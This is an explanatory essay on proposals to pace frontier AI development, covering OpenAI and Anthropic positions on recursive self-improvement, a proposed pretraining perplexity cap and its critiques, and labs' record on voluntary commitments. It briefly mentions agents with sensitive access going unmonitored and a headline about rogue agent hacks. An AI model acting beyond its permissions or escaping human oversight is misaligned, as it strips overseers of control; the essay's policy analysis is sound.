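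OpenAI has expressed caution about recursive self-improvement (RSI) while reporting progress toward automating AI research. In a November 2025 post, *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), it asked whether the whole field should slow down as it neared systems capable of RSI. In September 2026 it wrote that it didn't yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI", and that the benefits of automated research didn't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid RSI. In the same post, it said it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at about the same time.

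These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because OpenAI describes an automated researcher that would work under human supervision. But its September post doesn't name any decision that it will always leave to people, or any level of automation at which it would stop to check its safeguards. Without such a condition, the date OpenAI gives is a target that staff can work toward every day. The closest it comes to a limit is a promise to slow or stop development if it finds a risk unacceptable, which leaves the judgment to OpenAI.

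Anthropic similarly wrote in a June 2026 essay that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development, The Decoder reports. More than 1,100 employees of four leading labs then signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if needed. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and both companies endorsed it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic meanwhile kept building models, and its own chart includes unreleased ones from August, September and November. The November model is markedly more capable than the best one it sells (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)). Anthropic broke no promise by doing this, since the letter was a call for coordinated pacing, not for one lab to stop alone.

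Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the labs' pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic's August risk report also covers an instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources and no restrictions were not monitored, according to the contents list in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

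### A proposed limit on pretraining

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed something more specific. Labs would agree not to train models beyond certain limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. He suggested basing the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, the stage before RL. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p₁, p₂ and so on, then

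log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)/N

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Lower is better.

Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity in OpenAI's data on 13 models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, a six-month cap would hold back an improvement of 0.078, which would have taken three and a half years at the old rate.

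A cap on computing power could miss most of the progress. An Anthropic co-founder said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, the level at which California's AI safety law starts to apply. Perplexity tracks what a model can do more closely than computing power does, and reflects gains from better methods.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes the company's own curve, states that labs must avoid RSI without human oversight, and lists three drawbacks of basing a limit on perplexity. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic objected that a limit would give labs a reason to get more out of RL, which has its own alignment problems, and that labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Some evidence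 supports the first objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of RL.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, the forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a lab could also cheat. A model that never writes the letter Z gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but a lab might find subtler ones, such as changing how the model divides text into tokens. Larsen and colleagues also worry that if researchers keep improving their methods during a cap, the first lab to drop it could catch up very quickly, and anyone who stole the improvements could use them at once.

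They still support the proposal because even a temporary cap would give people more time, and labs could amend a first standard later. They would prefer to limit progress in training methods too, which would restrict the research loop directly. A cap on perplexity lets the loop continue and restricts only one use of its results. But a limit on training methods would be much harder to enforce, because an inspector can measure a trained model more easily than an idea.

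### Have labs kept earlier promises?

Voluntary limits on AI research are new, but researchers have scored labs on older commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed rubric and only public information to assess 16 companies on eight promises made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company that protects its models well but publishes nothing about it would also score zero, so the study is better evidence about disclosure than about security.

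Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) graded the safety frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The scores measure only the written frameworks, not whether the companies followed them.

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team whose goal was to build an automated alignment researcher. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received the promised share, and OpenAI disbanded the team that same month. Safety research was competing with products for scarce computing power.

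### The case for speed

OpenAI's main argument for continuing is that an automated researcher could also help solve alignment, secure critical infrastructure and build defences against dangerous agents. Slowing all AI research would slow this safety work too.

The argument depends on which kind of research speeds up more. Suppose that, at human speed, a dangerous capability is 24 months away and the safeguard against it is 30 months away.

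| Capability research | Safety research | Capability arrives | Safeguard arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human speed | Human speed | Month 24 | Month 30 |
| 2 times as fast | 2 times as fast | Month 12 | Month 15 |
| 2 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast | Month 12 | Month 20 |
| 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast | Month 12 | Month 10 |

Speed solves the problem only in the last row. An equal speedup shortens the dangerous period from six months to three, but the safeguard still arrives late, and governments and everyone else have half as long to prepare.

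In one encouraging Anthropic experiment on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, two human researchers spent a week recovering 23% of the performance lost to weak supervision, and a team of Claude agents later recovered nearly all of it. However, the task had a numerical score, so the agents could tell at once whether an idea worked. Much of safety research has no such score, including deciding whether a new model is safe to use. Capability research usually has one, and METR's finding that progress had doubled applied to well-specified tasks.

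OpenAI warns against assuming that safety will keep pace. A lab could improve the odds by reserving more of its agents and chips for safety, which would limit one part of the research loop while the rest continued. Anthropic's proposed measurements include how it allocates computing power, so outsiders may eventually be able to see whether a lab does this.
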